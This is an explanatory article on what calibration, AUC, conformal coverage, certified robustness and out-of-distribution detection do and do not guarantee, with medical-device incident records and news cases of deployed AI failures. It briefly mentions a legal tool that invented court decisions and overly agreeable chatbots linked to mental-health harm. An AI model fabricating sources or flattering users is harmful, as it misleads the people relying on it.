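# Failures of deployed AI systems that statistical guarantees did not prevent

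## What statistical guarantees promise, and on what conditions

A statistical guarantee on an AI model is a proved or measured statement about how often the model's outputs are right, stable or flagged as doubtful under stated conditions. Developers offer these guarantees as evidence that a model is fit for use in a hospital, a school or a car. A model can meet its statistical criteria and still contribute to a harmful failure, because the guarantee covers the model's outputs, while the benefit or harm depends on what people do with them.

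In Baltimore County, Maryland, school security staff reviewed and cancelled an alert from an AI gun-detection system after confirming there was no weapon. The principal, who according to the district's first account did not know it had been cancelled, passed the alert on, and armed police handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been eating a bag of crisps, The Banner reported.

Any detector with an error rate above zero makes some mistakes, and people caught this one quickly. A lower error rate would make such incidents rarer, but it would not have ensured that the principal heard about the cancellation.

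Most claims about the reliability of AI models take one of five forms: calibration, discrimination, conformal coverage, certified robustness and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Each has an exact definition, and much of the trouble begins when people assume more than that definition covers.

### Calibration

Many models give a number between 0 and 1 that users treat as a probability, such as a 30% risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Calibration is agreement between that number and observed frequency: of the cases that the model scores at 30%, about 30% turn out positive. If Y = 1 stands for a positive case, a model is perfectly calibrated when

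P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p

for every score p that it gives.

Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in their textbook, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, that a model which gives everyone the base rate is perfectly calibrated. Suppose 2% of a hospital's patients have sepsis and a model gives every patient a score of 2% without using their records. The model is perfectly calibrated, because 2% of the patients with that score have sepsis, but a nurse couldn't use its scores to decide whom to see first.

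A model that is calibrated in one population can also lose its calibration in another. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that its developers had fitted to 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. When researchers tried it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its risk estimates were too high overall and too extreme, so they had to re-estimate its coefficients. Calibration is usually lost because disease is more common at one hospital than at another, referral and treatment policies change over the years, or laboratories measure the same thing with different kits.

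Measurement is also difficult because few cases share exactly the same score. Testers normally sort the scores into bins and compare each bin's average score with its share of positive cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a sample of independent cases can put a reliable upper limit on this binned error for any population. They also prove that no such limit on the unbinned error of a model with continuously varying scores can shrink towards zero, however large the sample.

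Calibration error measured by grouping scores into bins can be much smaller than the error in the individual scores. In one example, every score is very close to 50%, but each input has its own slightly different score, and the input completely determines the outcome. With two bins, the measured error is almost zero because half the cases in each bin are positive. Yet each score is wrong by about 50 percentage points, because the outcome of each case is certain. A small calibration error in a validation study therefore describes groups of cases, and the tester chose those groups.

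### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The standard measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases caught against the share of negative cases wrongly flagged at every possible threshold (the score above which the system raises an alert). The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

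The AUC depends only on the order of a model's scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in a validation study of 894 women. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but the estimates would then be too low to justify advanced surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk.

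QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham both estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a validation study of two million British patients, their AUCs were 0.771 and 0.776 respectively, so NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better, but it overestimated their risk. Van Calster and colleagues reported in 2019 that, at the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 would select 110. A hospital that chose the model with the higher AUC would therefore have treated nearly twice as many men.

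Good discrimination and good calibration, even together, do not show that a model is useful in practice, according to the 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, because neither measure reflects how harmful a missed case or a false alarm would be. For the same reason, there is no AUC above which a model counts as useful.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction comes with a proof, whereas calibration and AUC are measurements. It can be added to any model, and it replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one at a rate the user chooses. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) discusses it using the example of a doctor who judges skin conditions from patients' photographs with a model's help. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the common variant, split conformal prediction, works.

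1. The developer holds out some cases with known answers that played no part in training, here 99 photographs with confirmed diagnoses. These are the calibration cases. (The word refers here to the setting of a cut-off, and not to the calibration of probabilities described above.)
2. For each of them the developer computes a score for how badly the true answer fits the model's output. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
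3. The developer sorts the scores and takes a quantile as the cut-off. For an error rate α and n calibration cases, this is the score in place (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With α = 10% and n = 99 it is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that it is 0.85.
4. For a new photograph, the set includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%. If the model gives eczema 50%, psoriasis 30% and melanoma 12%, the set is eczema and psoriasis.

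If C(X) is the set for input X and Y is the true answer, the guarantee reads

P(Y in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof ranks the new case's score among the 99 old ones. If the new case is the same kind of case as the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This argument doesn't depend on the model's quality, so coverage stays at 90% even with a bad model, but the sets grow large, perhaps too large to be useful.

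The proof depends on exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the cases is the same whatever their order. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Patients from a different hospital, or patients who arrive after a change in referral policy, may not be exchangeable with the calibration cases, and the proof doesn't apply if they aren't.

On election night in 2020, The Washington Post used a forecasting model based on conformal prediction. The method needs a representative sample, but the places that report first are usually small communities with more in-person voting. According to Stanford's news service, the model's builders therefore also assumed that the change since 2016 in a fully counted area would recur in similar counties. They checked this against every presidential election from 1992 onwards and found a close match. That is reasonable evidence for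 the assumption, but it comes from past elections and doesn't prove that the assumption would hold in 2020. Medical applications of conformal prediction also need a representative sample, including the one in *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026), which concerns radiotherapy planning.

Even where exchangeability holds, the coverage is an average over all cases. Suppose that 80% of patients belong to one group and 20% to another, and that the sets contain the right diagnosis for 94% of the larger group and 74% of the smaller. Overall coverage is then

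0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 74% = 75.2% + 14.8% = 90%,

and the guarantee holds exactly as stated. Patients in the smaller group nevertheless face an error rate of 26%, more than four times the 6% in the larger group. The developer can repair this by choosing a separate cut-off for each group, provided that somebody has thought of the groups in advance and has enough calibration cases from each. What nobody can have without further assumptions about the data is the stated coverage for each individual patient. Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that nonetheless describe conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty.

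The average is also taken over random draws of the calibration cases, so one particular system's long-run coverage can be above or below it. For independent cases, Angelopoulos and colleagues give a formula for this variation. With a 90% target, the standard deviation of long-run coverage is about 3 percentage points for 99 calibration cases and about 1 point for 999.

The set is unranked, so the doctor still has to choose between eczema and psoriasis, and Hullman and colleagues argue that the best way to use such a set is not well defined. A more worrying problem is that the coverage guarantee counts all mistakes equally. In the invented example, melanoma was left out of the set at 12%, but few doctors would ignore a 12% chance of melanoma if they saw the number.

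### Certified robustness

An attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Certified robustness is a proof that a model's output stays the same for every change to the input below a stated size. Randomised smoothing is a widely used way to obtain such a proof for large neural networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived the exact bound for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

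The method takes any classifier and builds a smoothed one from it. To classify an image, the smoothed classifier makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most frequent class. Let pA be the probability of the most frequent class under this noise, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The answer is then the same for every alteration of the image smaller than the radius

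R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of an alteration is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

An alteration shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies a little, and if the leading class wins by a wide margin, a small shift cannot overturn the result. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the formula gives a radius of about 0.64. If the leading class has 99% and the runner-up 1%, the radius grows to about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, the full range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

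The theorem assumes nothing about the original classifier, which is a great strength, but nobody can compute pA and pB exactly for a neural network. The smoothed classifier has to estimate them by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a high probability that the user sets. The sampling is slow, and *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) names the time needed as the main weakness of the approach in real applications. Noise also reduces accuracy. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, ordinary accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1. The σ = 0.25 classifier got 49% of images right with a certified radius of 0.5.

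For deployed systems, the meaning of the certificate matters more than these figures, some of which are old. The certificate proves only that small changes to the input leave the answer the same, and that answer may be wrong. A change that looks small to a person can also be large in the formula. Tilting a camera by a few degrees or moving a lamp so that it casts a new shadow can change many thousands of pixels by far more than 8 steps. Such changes lie outside the radius, so the theorem does not cover them.

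### Detection of unfamiliar inputs

Coverage and calibration both depend on new cases being like old ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection attempts to flag inputs that are unlike a model's training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, describes a detector that computes a score S(x) for each input x and flags the input if S(x) is at or above a threshold λ.

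The simplest score comes from the classifier's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated a low probability for the top class as a sign of an unfamiliar input. When a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise, it assigned its top class an average probability of 91%. That confidence was misleading as a probability but still useful for ranking, because real digits tended to get even higher values, and the AUC for telling noise from digits was 90%.

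The AUC here is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Benchmarks often add a second figure, the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) explains that this figure is useful in practice because the AUC summarises all possible thresholds, while a deployed detector uses only one, and each false alarm causes problems. Both figures are measured on unfamiliar inputs collected for the test, so they don't prove how well the detector will handle kinds of input that nobody thought to include.

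A flag marks an input as unfamiliar, which does not mean that the model will get it wrong. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best possible score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), the density of the input among unfamiliar data divided by its density among familiar data. This ratio does not depend on the model's prediction or on the consequences of an error. Even the best possible detector would therefore flag an unusual photograph that is easy to classify and pass an ordinary-looking one that the model gets wrong.

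### What an alert is worth

Many deployed systems show users only an alert when the score passes the threshold, without a probability or a set of answers. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of negative cases that do not. But the person who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is to be correct. This probability, called the positive predictive value, depends on how common the condition is.

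Take 10,000 patients, of whom 2% are ill, and an alarm with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. There are 200 ill patients, and the alarm catches 160 of them. There are 9,800 patients without the illness, and the alarm goes off for 10% of these, or 980. That makes 1,140 alerts, of which 160 are right: 14%. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

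where prevalence is the share of people who have the condition. The same alarm gives very different results in other populations of 10,000.

| Share of patients who are ill | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| 0.2% | 16 | 998 | 1.6% |

Sensitivity and specificity are the same in every row, so the AUC can be too. The invented figures are close to real ones. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) report an AUC of 0.938 for one emergency department, with a positive predictive value of 13.4% at 80% sensitivity and 94.7% specificity.

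Statisticians disagree about whether this counts against the AUC. Hendrycks and Gimpel consider it less than ideal when positive and negative cases differ greatly in number, so they also report a measure that depends on the base rate. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling the AUC misleading, since it measures ranking and is not meant to reflect the consequences of errors. The second view seems right about the statistic, but it does little to help a buyer who saw an AUC of 0.94 in a brochure and expected most alerts to be true.

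Whether 14% is too low depends on how much harm a false alert does. For ADNEX, a common recommendation is to choose advanced surgery when the probability of malignancy is 10% or more, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. The sepsis alarm in the example produces about six false alerts for each true one. If a false alert takes five minutes of a nurse's time and a true one can save a life, that ratio seems worthwhile, provided the nurse still goes to the bedside promptly after six false alerts in a row.

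### From input to outcome

That assumption is about a person, and none of the five kinds of statement covers it. Five links connect the state of the world to what happens to someone: somebody or something collects the input, the model produces an output, a person or another program reads the output, somebody takes an action, and an outcome follows. The statistical statements apply to the first two links.

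| Link | Statistical statement that covers it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Input collected | OOD detection: the input looks like or unlike the training data | Unfamiliar inputs in service resemble those in the test |
| Model output | Certified robustness: the output stays the same under small changes | The change is smaller than R |
| Model output | Conformal coverage: the set contains the true answer at the chosen rate, on average | New cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases |
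| Model output | Calibration and AUC: scores match frequencies, and positive cases rank higher | The population is like the one in the test |
| Output read | None; positive predictive value is information for the reader | The reader knows the figure for the local population |
| Action taken | None | |
| Outcome | None | |

The first link is only partly covered. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector checks only the inputs it receives, so it cannot check a blood test that nobody ordered.

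Net benefit, a measure used in medical statistics, weighs the good done by true positives against the harm done by false positives at a given threshold, which calibration and AUC do not. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which concerns appendicitis in children, distinguishes net benefit from calibration, the choice of a threshold and the clinical consequences, and criticizes the frequent confusion of the four. The usual calculation of net benefit assumes that everyone above the threshold gets the intervention and nobody below it does. But in a hospital ward or a school office, people may overlook an alert, distrust it, pass it on or cancel it, and a cancellation may not arrive.

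## Which cases count, and what incident records show

Many accidents with AI products have nothing to do with statistical guarantees. If the arm of a mammography machine swings into a patient, it makes no difference how accurately the software reads the images. If a company sells a model that nobody has tested, there is no guarantee to fall short. A failure bears on the limits of guarantees only if it meets three conditions:

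1. Before the failure, somebody had shown that the model met a statistical criterion, or its maker had credibly claimed that it did.
2. An investigator, regulator, court, research group or news organisation documented what went wrong.
3. A material cause lay in how people used the model, in the workflow around it or in how somebody read its output.

A cause is material if removing it would probably have prevented the harm even with the model's output unchanged. It need not be the only cause. In Baltimore County, the detector was also wrong, but if the district's first account is right, telling the principal that the alert had been cancelled would probably have prevented the harm.

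Thresholds are a borderline case. A vendor may deliver a model with a default threshold, and a hospital may keep it without working out how many alerts it will produce there. The choice of threshold counts as part of how the model is used, because it doesn't change the model's calibration or AUC. That choice can cause harm by itself. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) note in *From model failure to system harm* that a threshold that finds more cases can still worsen care if it sends specialists more referrals than they can handle.

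Cases chosen this way can show how failures arise but not how often, because the rule leaves out every tested model that people used without harm.

### How strong the earlier evidence was

The evidence that a model met its criterion ranges from a theorem to a claim in a sales brochure, so each case needs a label showing which kind of evidence it has.

| Label | What existed before the failure | Example |
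|---|---|---|
| Formal guarantee | A proof with stated conditions | Conformal coverage of 90%, or a certified radius |
| Measured criterion | A measurement on data by a known method | An AUC of 0.94 in a validation study |
| Vendor's claim only | A statement by the seller that outsiders cannot check | "Highly accurate" in a brochure |

The label describes only the evidence about the model. A vendor's claim may well be true, and a measured AUC may come from a hospital quite unlike the one where the failure happened.

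Very few cases involve a formal guarantee, mainly because few deployed products have one. The conditions these guarantees require, such as exchangeability, are hard to maintain outside a laboratory, and regulators often don't ask for a proof. Most AI medical devices reach US hospitals through the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 510(k) pathway, which requires manufacturers to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

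Even ordinary measurements are often missing from the public documents. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the FDA's decision summaries for 691 devices. Only 24% of the summaries gave sensitivity, 22% specificity and 6.2% AUC. Three summaries reported patient outcomes. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but outsiders have to rely on the summaries.

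The few devices that do have a coverage proof are also hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of 20 regulators' databases from around the world and found that most do not mark which devices use AI, which makes it hard even to begin searching for those with a coverage proof. Because so few systems have a formal guarantee that could fall short, the shortage of such cases is not evidence that formal guarantees protect people better.

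### 266 events with medical devices

The most systematic records come from medicine. American manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, and manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. The FDA collects the reports in a public database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), and doctors and patients can add their own.

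Researchers searched the FDA's MAUDE database for January 2015 to October 2021 and found 266 safety events involving 25 devices that use machine learning. The FDA had not recorded which devices used machine learning, so the researchers compiled 508 candidates from earlier lists, then checked the approval documents and marketing material of every device that appeared in a report. Two of the researchers classified each event independently, and a third helped settle disagreements.

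In 218 of the events (82%), the problem was with the data going into the device. In 203 of these, the device captured no data at all, so there was no unfamiliar input to detect. The cause was mostly a mechanical or electrical failure: scans stopped midway, parts broke and compression plates moved by themselves. Only 15 events involved faulty data, such as images with a portion cut off. Another 28 events (11%) arose within the device, and 25 of these were algorithm errors, such as a wrong measurement of heart rate or a higher insulin dose than expected.

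Use problems accounted for 18 events, or 7%. In 11 of them, somebody made a mistake in operating the device, such as choosing the wrong settings or positioning a patient wrongly. In the other 7, somebody used the device in a way that its instructions ruled out. Use problems were much more likely to harm patients than device problems were.

| Type of problem | Harmed a patient | Did not | Total | Share that harmed |
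|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use problem | 10 | 8 | 18 | 56% |
| Device problem | 33 | 215 | 248 | 13% |

The relative risk is 4.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 to 7.

In one of the use problems, a radiotherapy planner moved the target area with an accidental click, apparently while working from home on a small laptop screen during the COVID-19 pandemic. Whoever reviewed and approved the plan missed the change, and the patient's first treatment went to the wrong place. The report mentions no injury. A more accurate planning algorithm would not have prevented either mistake.

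Another case involved an over-the-counter electrocardiogram device that detects irregular heart rhythms. A person having a heart attack, with one of the heart's main arteries completely blocked, took a reading, got the result "normal sinus rhythm" and put off seeking emergency care. The user took the result to mean that nothing was wrong. It may have been correct, because the device classifies rhythm and, as its manufacturer pointed out, the rhythm can be normal during a heart attack. Four other users got the same result during heart attacks, and at least two of them sought help without delay. The device cannot detect heart attacks, as its labelling stated, so even perfect rhythm classification would not have warned any of the five users.

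A single mammography device supplied 184 of the 266 events (69%), so the 82% for data input largely reflects one machine. The comparison between use and device problems depends less on that machine. It accounts for 26 of the 43 harmful events, and nearly all of those 26 were device problems. Without it, 7 or 8 of the remaining 65 or so device problems harmed a patient (the uncertainty concerns one misplaced biopsy marker). That is 11% or 12%, close to the 13% in the table.

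Eighteen is still a small number. If the researchers had attributed three of the ten harmful use problems to the device instead, the relative risk would have dropped to about 3.3.

Uneven reporting is a more serious concern. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat could cause serious injury, but a person who misreads a result and comes to no harm has little reason to tell anyone. Harmless use problems are therefore likely to go unreported more often than harmless malfunctions, which alone would raise the share of reported use problems that involve harm. The figure of 4.2 compares reported events, and the ratio of risks per use could be quite different.

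### The same database with a different list of devices

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched MAUDE for reports from 2010 to 2023 on 823 cleared AI devices and found 943. A few products again accounted for most of the reports, but they were not the same products as before. A laboratory system that identifies microorganisms accounted for 319 reports and a blood-glucose monitor with a phone app for 275. The earlier researchers had left out blood-glucose meters because the approval documents gave no evidence that the meters use machine learning, so the statistics depend heavily on which devices are counted as AI.

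A product with many reports is not necessarily dangerous. Babic and colleagues suggest that the two manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting, and many of the glucose reports describe a user's mistake, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips.

Many reports also lack the detail needed to assign a cause. All 943 lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked its date (compared with 22% for medical devices in general), and 30% lacked the occupation of the person who reported it (compared with 13%). Manufacturers sometimes tried to find out more and got no answer. In the older set of 266 events, someone anonymously reported that an insulin-dosing system's treatment was overly aggressive and linked it to a death, but described no specific event, and the manufacturer could not confirm any.

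Reports about single patients also cannot show whether a device's probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease and the patient turns out not to have it. The device may still be working correctly, since one in five such patients should not have the disease. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated, but no individual report would reveal that. Babic and colleagues use this example to argue that manufacturers should provide regular performance updates. For the same reason, one can seldom confirm from MAUDE that a model was still meeting its statistical criterion when a failure occurred.

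### Recalls

A recall takes more than one person's complaint, so it might be stronger evidence of a problem than an event report. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recall events for 60 of them. 43% of these events came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost function.

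The remaining categories were physical hazards, biochemical hazards and changes after marketing. None was for use problems, so this breakdown cannot show how many recalls began with one. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used an international coding scheme that has a category for usage. Of the 903 devices it examined, 43 had been recalled. Usage was the most common problem on file for the recalled devices, appearing for 12 of them, followed by software (11) and output (10).

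Ren and colleagues estimate that devices with a usage problem on file have 3.3 times the hazard of recall of those without one. The 95% credible interval, 0.97 to 10.71, just includes 1, or no difference. The problem codes come from event reports and manufacturers' safety notices, so the estimate shows an association between records and does not prove that misuse led to the recalls. The files for 9 of the 43 recalled devices also include the code for insufficient information.

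Both studies found that recalls were more common among devices with less clinical evidence. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it. Among the devices Ren and colleagues studied, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Tinglong Dai, who worked on the study by Lee and colleagues, told the trade publication MedTech Dive why companies skip clinical studies: "Unfortunately, it's not required, and so people don't do it."

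A missing study may not be the cause of a recall, though. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software, and hardware can break even when the study was good. A reported study may also provide little information. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found details of the study design for only 4 of the 13 recalled devices that had a reported study.

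A software fault does not necessarily mean the model is bad. Lin and colleagues attribute 85 of 113 recalls to software, and in one of them the program could bring up a different patient when a user compared scans. The doctor would then be looking at the wrong patient even if a model had analysed every image correctly.

### Incidents in the news

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases from 2013 onwards, includes incidents from workplaces of all kinds. Users submit incidents with supporting sources, mostly news articles, and editors review them. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues used the language model GPT-5 to sort all 1,256 incidents up to November 2025. The model classed 286 as workplace incidents, and 214 of these involved tasks on which the researchers had surveyed workers.

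The survey covered what workers want from an AI system for a given task, such as whether it should be imaginative or practical. GPT-5 then judged from the news articles which traits each system had shown, and whether the incident would still have happened with the opposite trait. By this test, 179 of the 214 incidents (83.6%) came from a mismatch with what workers wanted.

The most common mismatch was a system that was "basic" where workers wanted "precise", which is hard to tell apart from an inaccurate system. In the legal cases, lawyers wanted a practical tool and got an imaginative one that invented court decisions, an error that a more accurate model would have prevented. The 83.6% figure therefore should not be read as the share of failures that arose in use. The researchers closely agreed with GPT-5's labels on samples of 100 incidents, which shows that the labelling was consistent,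 but not that the incidents would really have gone differently.

They also trace 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers' design choices. That figure is based on the preferences of 197 surveyed developers, who may not have built any of the systems involved.

Some individual entries fit the selection rule better than the percentages do. In one, an automated system that made decisions about field deployments raised false alarms, and engineers who recognised the alarms as false could not override the system.

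The collection also depends on press coverage, and De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues say it leans towards newsworthy harms in the United States. Excessive politeness appears as a cause in only 0.4% of the mismatched tasks in their data, although other researchers have linked overly agreeable chatbots to severe harm to mental health. Such harm may build up too slowly to make the news.

### Missing counts and assigned causes

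The FDA had cleared 1,357 AI devices by 2026, 1,059 of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports, doesn't record how often the devices are used. Ten reports could mean one failure in a hundred uses or one in ten million, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the database or use it to rank two products by safety. The AI Incident Database also lacks usage figures.

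Some failures are never recorded. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage program so unhelpful that doctors stop looking at it. The doctors would be unlikely to report this as a malfunction, so the manufacturer would have nothing to pass on. Yet a hospital that bought the program for its high AUC would get no benefit from it.

Interested parties supplied most of the causes recorded in the files. Manufacturers submitted 241 of the 266 reports in the older set, and several of them said that the device had worked as designed and the user was at fault. The manufacturer of the electrocardiogram device attributed the missed heart attacks to use error. The users did depart from the instructions, but that leaves open whether a frightened person could be expected to remember them.

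Similar failures can also be attributed to the device in one case and to its user in another. In January 2019 a hospital patient got a negative result from software that estimates blood flow in the coronary arteries. A later scan showed the result was wrong, and the patient needed urgent catheterisation. The manufacturer investigated and blamed an analyst's mistake, not the software. The classification of the 266 events includes a similar false negative from the same type of software, listed as an algorithm error.

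Studies that follow every use avoid some of these problems. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite one from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, where clinicians used a language model for advice. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. A later trial of the approach with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days.

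## What detectors of unfamiliar inputs see and miss

Few of the 266 medical-device events involved the kind of faulty data that an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector might flag. Even when the detector has an input to check, it can miss errors the model makes on ordinary inputs and flag unusual inputs that the model handles correctly.

### Errors on familiar inputs

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) uses brightened photographs to show that a classifier can be right about unfamiliar pictures and wrong about familiar ones. The classifier sorts small pictures into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, and gets 93.7% of the original test pictures right. Its accuracy falls to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. There is no particular brightness factor at which the pictures become unfamiliar. A detector that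 flagged every picture at factor 2 and none of the originals would reject about four correct answers for each wrong one, and would miss all the errors on the originals.

Guérin and colleagues therefore propose a different test for monitors, the components that reject doubtful predictions while a system is running. A good monitor rejects the model's wrong answers and accepts its right ones, whether or not the inputs resemble the training data. They call this out-of-model-scope detection, because a model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right.

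To see how far the two standards differ, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which was easy because they knew which images came from the familiar collection. They paired each of three familiar collections with nine unfamiliar ones: three with new kinds of object, three with altered images (brighter, blurred or pixelated) and three with deliberate attacks. They tested each pairing on two neural networks, for a total of 54 tests.

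In the 18 tests with new kinds of object, the perfect detector missed a median of more than 7% of the network's errors. It did worse on altered and attacked images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

These figures depend on how many of the test images are unfamiliar. Suppose a classifier with an error rate of 6.3% on familiar pictures receives 10,000 of them and 10,000 pictures of unknown objects. It makes 630 errors on the familiar pictures and 10,000 on the unknown objects, so a perfect detector of unknown objects catches 94% of the errors. Unknown objects are usually much rarer in deployment. If they make up 100 of 10,000 pictures, the classifier makes 100 errors on them and about 624 on the rest, and the same detector catches 14%.

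Which detector looks best also depends on whether detectors are judged by how well they catch unfamiliar inputs or errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six existing methods, and the rankings differed under the two standards. A method called Outside-the-Box, which draws boundaries around the network's internal representations of its training data, caught the largest share of errors, but the comparison on unfamiliar inputs did not show this. Leaving out training images that the network got wrong raised the method's average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, and about 68% of rejections were justified either way.

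### Detectors that measure distance or doubt

Real detectors are far from perfect even at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual methods measure either an input's distance from the training data in the network's internal representation or the model's uncertainty about the input's label, and that neither is the probability that the input came from a different source than the training data.

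A network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then given pictures of dogs. Its training had never required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so its representations of the two overlapped. A standard distance-based detector picked out the dogs with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

A model's uncertainty is also an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. Many photographs in ImageNet contain several objects, and a model may reasonably split its confidence between two labels for a desk with a keyboard on it. Detectors based on uncertainty had an AUC of only about 0.6 for telling such familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues also tested 14 models with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar inputs passed, and on average more than 60% of the unfamiliar inputs passed too.

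Several popular remedies fell short:

- Larger models help, but slowly. With the largest one, which had learned from internet-scale data, even a separator trained on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUC.
- Developers can train a model to be unsure about a sample of unfamiliar images. This improved detection on most collections with new kinds of object, but it cut accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by more than 10%.
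- Adding an "other" class works when the examples resemble what comes later. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognised bottles and cans as "other" but had trouble with hamsters and mice.
- Bayesian methods and ensembles of models estimate the uncertainty that comes from having limited data. That uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, although unfamiliar inputs do not become any rarer.

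The two critiques differ on what counts as a mistake. If a detector flags the photograph of the desk, Li and colleagues count it as a false alarm, since the photograph is familiar. Guérin and colleagues' standard allows that the flag may be useful, because the model is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low. A dog confidently labelled a cat is a failure by either standard. Guérin and colleagues' standard seems better for safety, since a wrong answer can do harm whether or not the input is familiar. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, also uses it.

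### The case for using them anyway

Guérin and colleagues want to keep existing detectors. They point out that most can look for a model's errors without modification, so much of the remedy is to test them differently. *Monitizer* (2024), which presents software for designing and comparing monitors, argues that monitors are an easier alternative to proving a practical neural network safe, which is essentially infeasible. It also describes the field as a search for good heuristics, and "heuristics" is a fair description of what buyers get.

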